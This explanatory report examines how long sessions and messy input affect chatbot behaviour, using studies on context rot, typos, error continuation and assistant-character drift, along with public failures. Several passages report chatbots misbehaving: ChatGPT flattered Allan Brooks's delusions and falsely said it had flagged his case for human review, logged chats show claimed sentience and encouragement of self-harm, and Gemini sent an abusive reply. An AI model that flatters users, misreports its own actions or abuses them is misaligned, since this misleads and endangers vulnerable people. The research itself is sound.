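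Repeating a prompt can improve accuracy because a language model processes text from left to right, and its processing of each token can draw only on earlier tokens. If a list comes before the question about it, the model processes the whole list without access to the question. In a doubled prompt, the second copy of the list follows the first copy of the question, so the model can use the question when it processes the list again. As this explanation predicts, multiple-choice scores rose most when the options came first. In one of the purpose-built tasks, which asked for the 25th name in a list of 50, doubling the prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so the benefit comes from the repeated content.

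The benefit mostly disappeared when Leviathan and colleagues told the models to think step by step. Doubling the prompt then improved results in 5 of 28 tests, worsened them in 1 and made no significant difference in the other 22, probably because a model that reasons first often restates the question. They ran the tests in early 2025, and today's assistants, many of which reason before answering, may gain little from repetition.

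Other studies found smaller effects. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) repeated only the question, not the passage it was about, and accuracy did not change. *PARTREP* (2026) repeated whole prompts and found that a small Qwen model gained more than 1.6 points on average, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 62.5% to 60.3%. On the same test, a Gemma 4 model fell from 74.0% to 72.9% and a Llama 3.2 model rose from 54.1% to 54.8%.

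## What happens in very long sessions?

A session can be long in three ways. It can fill the context with text, even in one turn, as when a user pastes in a 200-page contract. It can have many turns with hardly any text, such as a hundred greetings. It can also be one of many chats over several weeks, each of which may be short, with stored notes about the user, usually called memory, that can carry details from one chat into the next.

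The shop owner's conversation is fairly short. If its forty messages averaged 300 tokens, they would total about 12,000 tokens, and some Claude models can hold a million in their context window.

### More text, same question

The effect of extra text is hard to test by itself because longer inputs usually bring harder tasks. Summarising twenty documents, for example, takes more work than summarising two. Hong, Troynikov and Huber avoided this problem in *Context Rot* (2025) by asking the same question each time and changing only the amount of irrelevant text around the answer.

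Hong and colleagues hid a single sentence, the "needle", in a long text of essays or research papers, then asked models a question that the needle answered. One question was about the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate, and the needle contained that advice. They wrote eight needles for each of two topics, some worded much like the question and others more loosely related to it. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, at eight text lengths and with the needle in eleven positions.

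Accuracy fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the needle's wording was less similar to the question's. The better models found even the less similar needles in short texts, so those needles were not too hard in themselves. The needle's position made no notable difference.

The researchers then added distractors, sentences that resemble the needle but don't answer the question, such as a tip from a college professor. One distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, with larger drops in longer texts. Claude models often replied that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. The shop owner's ten garment descriptions could act as distractors for one another if she later asks which jacket had the wool lining.

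The kind of text matters as well as the amount. Hong and colleagues shuffled the sentences of the essays, which kept the length and topic the same but removed the line of argument. On average, all 18 models found the needle more often in the shuffled text. This surprised the researchers, who have no explanation for it.

"Context Rot" used 306 questions about a user's past conversations with an assistant as its closest test to a real chat. Models received either the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version. Letting models reason first raised scores on both versions, but scores on the short version remained higher. One question asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and planting tomatoes. Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't give the dates, although it did. Such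 replies account for much of the Claude models' drop in scores on the full history, and they are less harmful than invented dates would be.

Hong and colleagues also tested repetitive text by asking models to copy a passage of 25 to 10,000 words that repeated one word, such as "apple", with a single "apples" somewhere in it. Every model copied less accurately as the passage got longer. At around 5,000 words, the small Qwen3-8B sometimes abandoned the task and wrote about needing a break and perhaps going to the beach. In this test the output grows along with the input, so the errors aren't due to longer input alone.

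Chroma, the company that published these tests, sells software that finds relevant passages to put in a model's context, so it benefits when long contexts look unreliable. It did release its code for others to check. The tested models are more than a year old, and newer ones may degrade less. The tests measure whether a model finds or copies information, not whether its tone, judgment or safety changes as a conversation goes on.

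### Many turns and weaker safeguards

The best-known evidence on safety comes from OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published that August after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later gives an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

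OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate this problem, and it can see far more long conversations than any outside researcher. But in its statement, it didn't give a failure rate or say how many messages it takes for the trouble to begin. It also didn't separate the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of what people write in it. Someone who is still discussing suicide after a hundred messages may be in a worse state, and may be asking for different things, than someone who mentions it once.

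OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that new training increased safe responses in long test conversations by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The company also chose cases it expected to be difficult, and it compared an updated system with an older one, not long conversations with short ones. The results are evidence that developers can reduce the problem, but they don't show how large it was.

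In these test conversations, earlier messages change the meaning of a later request. A question about medication doses looks harmless until the model considers what the user wrote an hour before. The long history is useful here because a model that received only the last message would have no reason for caution.

OpenAI applies the same idea across separate chats. A second model writes short notes about serious warning signs, and ChatGPT can use them in later conversations for a limited time. On GPT-5.5 Instant, the default ChatGPT model at the time, the notes raised safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI again did not give the starting rates. Memory can therefore make a chatbot safer over weeks of use, though the best-documented case of long use went badly.

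### Allan Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, came to believe, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he had discovered a powerful new mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that Brooks had no history of mental illness and spent 300 hours in the conversation over about three weeks, or roughly 14 hours a day.

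Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read the transcripts with Brooks's permission. They are over a million words long, more than all seven Harry Potter books combined. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes replies in which the chatbot presented signals from Brooks's future self as evidence that he couldn't die, encouraged him to build a tractor beam, and urged him to report security flaws to government agencies.

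When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. It said it was doing so, and later said that it had submitted several critical flags and that the case was marked for human review. None of this was true. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't trigger a human review and has no information about automatic flags. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which sent him instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him and the memories it had stored.

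OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had already built automatic classifiers for some of this behavior. Adler ran some of them on a sample of 200 messages, and they labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*. Futurism reports that more than 90% affirmed his "uniqueness".

The transcripts don't establish that the length of the conversation was to blame. The 85% rate is an average for one sample, so it doesn't show whether agreement increased over the three weeks. If ChatGPT agreed just as readily on the first day, the problem was in the model from the start, and the length only gave the delusion time to grow. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member whom Nolan quotes, points to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. An OpenAI spokesperson told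 Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved its responses to people in distress.

A million words come to more than a million tokens, so even the largest Claude context could not hold them. ChatGPT must have written its later replies with only part of the record available, perhaps supplemented by stored memories, so this is not simply a case of an overfull context either.

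Brooks broke free with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. That fits the idea that the accumulated conversation was part of the problem, because Gemini started without it. But Gemini is also a different model, so a new ChatGPT conversation would have been a better comparison. Adler recommends that companies nudge users to end long sessions and start new ones. Laban and colleagues make a similar recommendation for piecemeal requests.

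### Chat logs from people who reported harm

One man's transcripts can't show what is typical, even among people with similar experiences. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) draws on logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o and 12% with GPT-5.

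The researchers read samples of the logs and developed 28 codes, or labels, for individual messages:

| Category | Codes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 6 | The chatbot gives the user's ideas grand significance |
| Relationship | 4 | The user or chatbot expresses romantic interest |
| Harm to self or others | 8 | The chatbot discourages suicide |
| Delusional content | 8 | The chatbot claims to be sentient |
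| Mental health | 2 | The user describes feeling isolated |

Gemini 3 Flash then scored every message on the relevant codes, using the three preceding messages as context. The researchers checked it by labelling 560 messages themselves, and the model matched their majority verdict 77.9% of the time. Its reliability varied greatly by code, and agreement was barely better than chance on whether a chatbot misrepresented its abilities. Two researchers also read every message that the model had labelled as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicide labels and 82 of the 133 violence labels.

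The logs have much in common with Brooks's transcripts. Chatbots gave the user or the conversation grand significance in 37.5% of their messages and claimed or implied sentience in 21.2%. The overall rate of sycophancy is less certain. The paper puts it above 70% in one place and above 80% in another, and its definition includes summarising what the user wrote to signal understanding, which a chatbot might do in any helpful conversation.

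Chatbots responded inconsistently to people in crisis. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. The paper gives conflicting figures, 17% and 33%, for how often chatbots encouraged violence after users expressed violent thoughts. These rates combine responses from early and late in conversations, so they can't show whether safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on, as OpenAI has said they do.

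Moore and colleagues examined length more directly by estimating how much longer a conversation continued after a given kind of message. In outline, their model is

$$\log M = \alpha + \beta C + \gamma T$$

Here $M$ is the number of messages remaining, $C$ is 1 if the current message has a particular code and 0 if not, and $T$ is the message's relative position in the conversation. After a message with the code, the rest of the conversation is $e^{\beta}$ times as long on average. That factor was more than two for romantic interest from either side.

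This result concerns what follows a romantic message, so it may be better evidence that romantic talk prolongs chats than that long chats produce romantic talk, which is the usual worry. Alternatively, people who are already attached to the chatbot may both write romantic messages and stay longer. Moore and colleagues describe their findings as correlations and call for studies that can identify causes.

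The median conversation in the logs had 14 messages, while the mean works out to about 82, so a small number of very long conversations must account for much of the total. Each person contributed about 20,600 messages on average, often across hundreds of separate chats rather than in one continuous chat.

The way the researchers selected logs limits what we can conclude from them. The project's recruitment page, SPIRALS, opens by asking whether visitors have had a harmful experience with a chatbot, and other logs came through a support organisation and from journalists. The researchers also excluded logs with no sign of delusions. This selection makes sense for describing how delusional conversations unfold, but it means the logs can't be used to estimate how often heavy use leads to delusions. Without logs from equally heavy users who came to no harm, it's also hard to know which of these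 behaviors were unusual.

### Long tasks that models complete

Models can complete long pieces of work, which suggests that length alone doesn't ruin their behavior. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task can take a skilled human before the model's success rate falls to half. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the figure for the best models was about one hour.

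A 27-hour horizon measures the human labour a model can replace, not how long the model works, and models usually finish much faster than people (METR, 2026). Still, a task of that size normally involves reading many files, running programs and correcting mistakes, so the model must keep to one aim through many steps. The software around the model may summarise or drop older text, so a long task doesn't always fill the context.

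The estimates are rough. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 27-hour estimate could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours, and even 12 hours of skilled work is a long task.

METR's tasks are also much tidier than the shop owner's messages. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as self-contained and well specified, whereas most real work depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that performance in real use is far lower than in METR's tests. He compared estimates based on those tests with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the test-based horizons were 33 times as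 long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Vague or incomplete instructions may explain some of that difference, but real projects also differ in their goals, their tools and the difficulty of judging success.

How success is judged also matters in METR's own results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Long tasks can also cause problems of their own. In 2026 OpenAI paused internal access to a model built for long-running tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed.

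### Length and content

A long software task probably differs from Brooks's conversation largely because of what accumulates in the context. During a software task, much of the new text comes from files, error messages and test results. If a program crashes, the error message contradicts any earlier claim that the program works. In Brooks's chats, most of the new text was his own ideas and ChatGPT's praise for them. Little in the conversation contradicted either of them, and he got an outside check only when he turned to Gemini.

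The two kinds of session also have different measures of success. METR scores whether a model completes the task, so a model that flattered its user in every message could still pass. The 27-hour result is good evidence against models becoming incapable in long sessions, but much weaker evidence about whether they stay honest with a distressed person, which is the problem OpenAI described.

To find the cause, researchers need to vary length and content separately. Hong and colleagues did this for finding information in a text, and Soligo and colleagues nearly did so for conversations in their tests of Gemma 3. Over eight turns, the model's replies became frustrated after repeated rejections but not after neutral messages, and the rejections had much the same effect when they all arrived in one message. For that model and that failure, content mattered far more than the number of turns. But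 eight turns is very short compared with three weeks, and frustration is a different problem from agreeing with a delusion.

A similar experiment on safeguards could place the same message from a person in crisis after 10 or 200 turns of either practical work or flattering personal talk. If replies got worse after 200 turns of both kinds, length itself would be a cause. If they got worse only after the personal talk, its content would be the more likely cause. Even a fairly short discussion may have an effect. Moore and colleagues cite Geng and others (2025), who found that models' answers to a moral dilemma changed substantially after ten rounds of discussion.

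One user in the Stanford logs brought back the behavior without a long conversation. The user asked the chatbot to write a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted that message into one new chat after another and kept revising it. Opening a new chat removes the old conversation from the context, but it's much less of a fresh start if the user pastes the most influential part back in.

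## Why would harmless input change a model's behaviour?

Harmless input could change a model's behaviour in at least four ways. Misspelled words break into unfamiliar tokens. Models tend to continue patterns in their own earlier replies. Post-training may include too few conversations with this kind of input. And some conversations move a model away from its usual assistant character. Several of these can happen at once. Some are supported by controlled experiments, while others are plausible guesses.

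### Misspelled words break into unfamiliar tokens

A language model doesn't receive text as letters. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list. Developers usually build that list by repeatedly merging the strings that most often occur together in a large sample of text, so common words get a token of their own and rare strings split into several. One wrong letter can turn a familiar token into unrelated pieces, as in these examples from two studies of the problem:

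| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| young | young |
| youneg | you + neg |
| develoment | de + vel + oment |

Models often recover the intended word even from pieces unrelated to its meaning, such as "you" and "neg" for "young". In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took words that Llama 2 7B normally receives as single tokens and broke them up, either by splitting the correctly spelled word, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", or by adding a typo. At each of the model's layers (its successive stages of processing), they checked whether the internal values at the word's last piece were closest to those for the original word. At the best layer, this was true of more than 80% of the correctly spelled words but only about 40% of the misspelled ones.

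Attention carries information between positions in the text. In the first few layers, it carries information from the earlier pieces of a word to its last piece, and other components then supply the whole word. Whether this works can depend on how the word is split. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) found that splitting "advanced" into "ad" + "vanced" barely changed Llama 2's predictions, but after "advance" + "d" the model continued as if "d" began a new word. They tested only correctly spelled words, but their result suggests why two equally small typos might do different amounts of harm.

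The rest of the sentence can also help a model recognise a misspelled word. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, had models name a word from its definition and looked for neurons that were unusually active when the definition contained typos. Some were in the middle layers, which draw on wider context. Switching off the 0.5% most responsive neurons in a small Gemma 2 model lowered its accuracy on misspelled definitions from 86% to 73%, while switching off random neurons made almost no difference. Accuracy on clean definitions also fell, from 100% to 84%, so these neurons do more than handle typos. For scrambled words, however, *Word Form Matters* (2025) concludes that models rely mainly on the letters of the word itself and do worse as the scrambling increases. That fits the finding by Hu and colleagues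 that several errors in one word do more harm than the same number spread across many words.

A typo breaks a word into unfamiliar tokens and removes some information. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied the first effect alone by splitting the words in prompts at random while leaving their spelling intact. Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its normal score, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1%. Unfamiliar tokens therefore have a fairly small effect on the strongest of these models in English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that the effect varies widely by language, model and task.

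If tokens are the main problem, a model that processes text one character at a time should handle typos better. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) tested this in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, using models that judge how similar two sentences are. When 10% of the characters were replaced at random, the character-level model kept 70% of its score on clean text, while three ordinary models kept 49–55%. Removing whole words affected all four about equally, as expected if tokens are the main problem.

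Tao and colleagues report that character errors disturb the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as missing words do. That ratio is for equal percentages of characters and words, and a text has far more characters than words. The difference per error is smaller. At the 10% rate, one wrong character changed about three tokens, and one missing word changed between one and two.

In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 small base models that differed only in their tokenisers. The model that read text as single bytes, which in English are single letters, lost 4% of its clean score when the input had English spelling and grammar errors, compared with an average of 11% for all 14. But with a broader mix of English noise, including typos, scanning errors and stray spaces, it lost 14%, almost the same as the average of 15%. The test has only 40 basic general-knowledge questions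 per language, so small differences mean little. Still, breaking words into unfamiliar tokens probably explains only part of the lost accuracy. If a well-trained character-level assistant lost as much accuracy to typos as an ordinary one, unfamiliar tokens would explain little of the loss.

### Models continue the patterns in their own replies

Base models tend to continue text in the style in which it starts. When Zheng and colleagues gave base models correctly spelled questions split into single characters, the replies included words such as "haviin" and "keeep", as if the models were copying misspellings. Tuned models answered fluently, even though they were no better than chance at telling a re-split word from a misspelled one.

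The fluency appeared during supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns to imitate example replies. In further experiments with a small Llama model, this fluency depended on training examples that clearly marked where the user's message ended and the reply began. Without those markers, the share of common English words in the model's replies fell from 79% to 7%.

A user's typos are therefore unlikely to spread into a tuned model's replies. The model's own earlier replies may have more influence because they are assistant turns, like the reply it writes next. Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) by planting errors in a model's history.

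The task was to keep a running total. The model received a list of words, each with a number attached, and every turn named one word whose number it had to add. If the total is 20 and the next word is worth −7, the right answer is 13. If the history mistakenly gives the total as 25, the right answer is 18, because the scoring checks only whether the model added the new number correctly to the previous total. One wrong answer therefore doesn't automatically make the next one wrong.

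This way of scoring also separates the effect of past errors from chance. If a model gets each step right with a constant probability $p$, its chance of getting $t$ steps in a row right is $p^t$. At 99% accuracy per step, that chance falls to 50% after about 69 steps, even if earlier errors don't affect later ones. Sinha and colleagues asked whether accuracy on each step also falls.

The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong ones, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history was fully correct, the largest models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect, but the smaller models still did worse than at the start, so length alone had some effect. As the share of errors rose, accuracy fell in the large models too. The models may have treated the wrong sums as examples of a task other than ordinary addition. Even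 then, they would be continuing a pattern, and the harm to a user who wants correct sums would be the same.

Reasoning removed the effect in the models that Sinha and colleagues tested. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, may make it less likely to continue whatever is in the context. Another possible reason they give is that the history left out the models' earlier reasoning, and their new reasoning didn't refer back to old answers. Asking ordinary models to work step by step did not remove the effect, and asking them to check their earlier answers gave mixed results. Dropping older turns from the context helped.

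This is good evidence that errors can lead to more errors, but it comes from a very artificial task, and only one family of reasoning models was immune. The reasoning models that Laban and colleagues tested did no better than other models when requests came in pieces, so reasoning doesn't protect against every kind of early mistake. Sinha and colleagues also examined records of failed attempts at more realistic tasks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled the effect they had found. Those percentages are probably too high, because a model that can't do a task will also fail at it repeatedly.

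Tone can build up in a similar way. Hiding Gemma 3's earlier replies kept most of its frustration scores low, although a comparison of its base and tuned versions suggests that post-training created the tendency toward frustration.

Researchers can test this explanation in other settings by replacing a model's poor replies with good ones and leaving the user's messages unchanged. If later replies didn't improve, the explanation would be wrong for that setting. Li and colleagues ran a similar test by blanking out earlier replies, with mixed results.

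### Thin coverage in post-training

If the tuning data includes few conversations of some kind, such as ones with forty messages or ten copies of a template, tuning may only weakly shape the model's behaviour in them. Training reduces the average loss, a measure of error, over all the tuning data, and a rare kind of conversation barely affects that average. If it makes up one conversation in a thousand, halving the loss on it from 2 to 1 lowers the average by only 0.001, about as much as lowering the loss on all the other conversations by 0.001. Training can therefore look nearly complete while the model's replies to the rare kind are still poor.

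In Seegmiller and Preum's study, models tuned on one user group did poorly on another group's prompts, even though those prompts were no harder to predict. This may point to a gap in the tuning data rather than in pretraining.

Adding the missing kind of input to training also tends to help. Tao and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 7B model further on noisy text. Its accuracy on a sentiment test rose by 19% when three in ten characters or words were damaged, and its accuracy on clean text didn't change. Shah repaired Gemma 3 in a similar way. But training on examples that resemble a test nearly always improves the score, so these results don't show that a shortage of such examples caused the original problem.

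There is also good evidence that models can generalise well beyond their tuning examples. This contradicts the simplest version of the hypothesis, that models fail at whatever their tuning data lacks. The models that Zheng and colleagues tested had never been tuned on randomly split words, but they coped with them. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) tracked OLMo 2 7B through training and found that its success on re-split programming problems rose sharply at supervised fine-tuning, along with its success on ordinary ones.

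Thin coverage in the tuning data can explain a failure only if trained behaviour stops carrying over to new inputs at some point, and that point is hard to predict. The failure may also come from something the tuning data contains. For example, Gemma 3's frustration could come from tuning data with too few calm replies to repeated rejection, or with too many apologetic replies.

The link between how often a kind of conversation appears in the tuning data and how well a model behaves in it is still mostly an inference. Researchers could test it directly by tuning copies of one base model on equal amounts of data with different shares of long, fragmentary or repetitive conversations. If models tuned on a larger share behaved no differently in those conversations, a shortage of such data would be a poor explanation for the change in behaviour. Outside researchers could run this test with *Olmo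 3*, since its tuning data is public.

### Drift from the assistant character

A tuned model writes as a helpful assistant by default, but it can also write as other characters, such as a pirate or a doctor. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the assistant character inside three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B).

They told each model to play 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a bard. With five sets of instructions per role and 240 questions, this produced 1,200 replies for each role. A judge model discarded the replies that didn't fit the role. For the rest, Lu and colleagues recorded the model's activations, the numbers that represent its internal state as it writes, and averaged them to get one list of numbers per role. They did the same for replies in the model's normal assistant character. The Assistant Axis is the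 difference between the two averages:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

A reply's position on the axis shows how closely the model's internal state resembles its normal one. To check that the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues artificially shifted the models' internal states along it. Shifting them away from the assistant end made the models more likely to claim another identity, such as that of a person born in São Paulo. Larger shifts often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

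Lu and colleagues then had three other models play users in four kinds of conversation, running 100 conversations of each kind for up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near their usual position during coding and writing help but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Messages that kept them near that position included bounded tasks, technical questions and requests for edits. Messages that moved them away from it included emotional disclosures, demands that the model reflect on its own nature, and requests to write in a particular voice.

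The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in a reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in the change from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and less on its previous position. Drift may therefore build up largely because the user keeps sending the same kind of message, and a practical question might bring the model back.

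The drift matters because it goes along with worse behavior. In one simulated conversation, Qwen encouraged a user's growing belief that they were awakening an AI. Lu and colleagues replayed the conversation while holding the model's internal state near its normal range:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $h$ is the internal state, $v$ is the axis scaled to length one, $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the position along it and $\tau$ is the minimum allowed position. The formula raises any position below $\tau$ to $\tau$ and leaves other positions unchanged. With this restriction, Qwen responded with appropriate caution and no longer encouraged the delusion. This is evidence that the drift helped cause the behaviour, but the restriction was tested on only a few harmless conversations. The larger test, in which harmful replies fell by nearly 60%, used deliberate attacks.

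None of the four kinds of conversation was designed to include typos, repeated templates or runs of greetings. The shop owner's requests for descriptions and edits resemble the messages that kept models from drifting, so this mechanism predicts little drift over her day, even if she types badly. It is more likely to explain conversations like Allan Brooks's, although those were with a different model and lasted for weeks. If a long practical session full of typos moved models as far as an emotional conversation did, the type of conversation would matter less than Lu and colleagues suggest. The stories that Claude Mythos Preview wrote in response to repeated greetings may fit the theatrical end of the axis, but testing this would require measurements inside that model.

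Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant character. This could be because the post-training data contains too little messy, repetitive or low-effort input, but they didn't examine that data. They also tested models without reasoning, so the results may not apply to current assistants.

### Long runs of one word

A long run of the same word can disturb a model for a more specific reason. Many models give the first token of a text unusually heavy attention, an effect researchers call an attention sink. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* that the first attention layer marks the opening token, and that a few neurons in a later layer respond to the mark by giving the token very large internal values, which then attract attention.

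A long run of one word confuses the marking step. At each position, attention takes a weighted average of information from that position and the ones before it, with weights $a_j$ that add up to 1. If every token in the run supplies the same information $u$, the average is

$$\sum_j a_j u = u$$

When a word is repeated, the first layer's attention averages over identical copies, so the result is the same for one copy as for hundreds. Any text before the run also counts towards the average, but its share shrinks as the run gets longer. The layer's output for the repeated word therefore grows closer to its output for a single word at the start of a text. The model then treats many of the copies as the first token, attention concentrates on them, and the reply can drift into unrelated text.

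Yona and colleagues found this pattern in several Llama models and in Mistral, and a targeted correction to the models' processing fixed the problem without lowering their performance on other tasks. The pattern may help explain why models made mistakes when Hong and colleagues had them copy long passages of one repeated word, although that study used different models. It doesn't apply directly to a user who sends "hi" a hundred times, because the model's replies separate the greetings.

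### Which mechanisms fit which kinds of mess

| Kind of mess | Mechanisms that could explain a change | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled or garbled words | Unfamiliar tokens, along with the loss of letters | Strong for part of the damage, from measurements inside models and matched comparisons |
| Pasted menus and fragments | Thin coverage | Weak, mostly inference |
| A request that arrives in pieces | Continuation of early answers; thin coverage | Moderate for continuation, weak for thin coverage |
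| A detail the user never supplies | None needed, since the model lacks the information | Strong |
| "Try again" after every answer | Continuation of errors and tone; a tendency from post-training | Moderate, but for tone mainly from Gemma 3 |
| The same greeting or template many times | Continuation of the format; thin coverage | Weak |
| One word in a long unbroken run | Confusion with the start of the text | Strong in older open models |
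| A long session of practical work | Continuation of errors; length itself | Strong in an artificial task, weaker for models that reason |
| A long emotional or delusional conversation | Drift from the assistant character; continuation; thin coverage | Moderate for drift with simulated users, weak for the others |

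## Which public chatbot failures fit this pattern?

Three widely reported chatbot failures involved messy input or long sessions. In November 2024 Gemini sent an abusive reply to a student who was pasting in exam questions. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave confused or hostile replies in long chats, some with users who were provoking it. In summer 2025 Gemini filled its replies with self-criticism while trying to fix faulty code. The companies have published little about the causes, so most explanations are guesses.

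### Gemini, November 2024

A 29-year-old student in Michigan was using Gemini for coursework on ageing. One reply called him "a burden on society" and ended "Please die. Please." He was frightened for more than a day, according to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*.

His sister posted screenshots on Reddit with a link to a copy of the conversation on Google's own site. That copy is good evidence that the reply was real. In *The Machine Snaps* (2024), a discussion thread about the incident, one commenter pointed out that nobody seemed to know how an outsider could fake such a page.

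The abusive reply came after about 20 prompts, as Morales, in *Gemini AI tells the user to die*, reported. The student had pasted in essay and test questions about the problems of older adults, including elder abuse, and Gemini had answered them normally. His last message contained, in this order:

- a statement about children who live in households headed by a grandparent
- the answer options for question 15, run together as "TrueFalse"
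- the heading of question 16, with its value of one point
- the word "Listen" on a line of its own
- a statement that people's social networks expand as they age
- the answer options for question 16, again run together

This message is clearly messy input. It contains no request, though a person who had seen the earlier questions would know to answer "true" or "false" twice. It also isn't about abuse, since the questions on that topic came earlier.

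The shared page doesn't include Google's hidden instructions to the model or the settings it ran with, so it isn't a full record of what produced the reply.

Google told CBS News that language models sometimes give "non-sensical responses", and that it had acted to prevent similar responses. Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'* reproduces a statement on X in which Google said the incident appeared to be isolated and that it was working to stop people from sharing or continuing the conversation. Google later told Fox Business that its investigation had found no systemic problem, but that it could not rule out a malicious attempt to produce the reply. It does not appear to have published a cause or explained how it searched for similar cases.

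The student told CBS News that he did nothing to provoke the reply, but some readers suspected a trick. In the *Gemini AI tells the user to die* (2024) forum thread, one took the word "Listen" as a sign of a hidden audio file. Another noted that Google had just begun letting paying users upload files to customised versions of Gemini, and that such a file might have carried hidden instructions. Neither had direct evidence, and "Listen" is more likely the label of a button on the test page that reads the question aloud. If someone planted instructions, the incident was an attack rather than a case of messy input.

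### Rival explanations of the reply

If the student did nothing unusual, at least four explanations remain. One popular theory online was that the conversation resembled a science-fiction story in which a person gives a machine one chore after another without thanks until the machine turns on them. A model trained on many such stories might continue the pattern. Claude Mythos Preview wrote stories in response to repeated greetings, so repetition can lead a model into fiction, although those stories were playful.

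Another explanation is the subject of the questions. Niusha Shafiabady, a computer scientist, told Information Age that Gemini had failed to answer the question and instead produced text based on the conversation's negative theme. A reader commenting on Morales's article suggested, more specifically, that Gemini had given an example of verbal abuse against an older person without quotation marks or an introduction.

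The reply's wording gives some support to both theories. "You are not needed" and "a burden on society" are things an abuser might say to an old person. But the reply is addressed to "you, human", which fits the story better.

The garbled last message could also have been the cause. *Regarding viral post where gemini tells user to "please die"*, a post on Google's developer forum, points out that the reply came right after the student pasted in stray text from the test page. Its author thinks the model was responding to signs that the student was cheating, but confusion would explain the timing just as well. None of the typo experiments described earlier reported abuse of this kind, though they used single questions rather than messages at the end of a long conversation.

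A commenter in *The Machine Snaps* proposed a variant in which the oldest text had dropped out of the context. The remaining text would then have started partway through a line about harassment and intimidation, which the model might have treated as an instruction. The commenter first thought this line came from Google's hidden instructions, then decided the user had probably pasted it. A reader in the forum thread on Morales's article thought the context window was large enough for the whole conversation, in which case nothing would have dropped out.

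The last explanation is chance. A model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated, so a very unlikely reply will occasionally appear. To use invented numbers, if one reply in ten million were abusive and users received 100 million replies a day, about ten replies a day would be abusive, regardless of what users typed.

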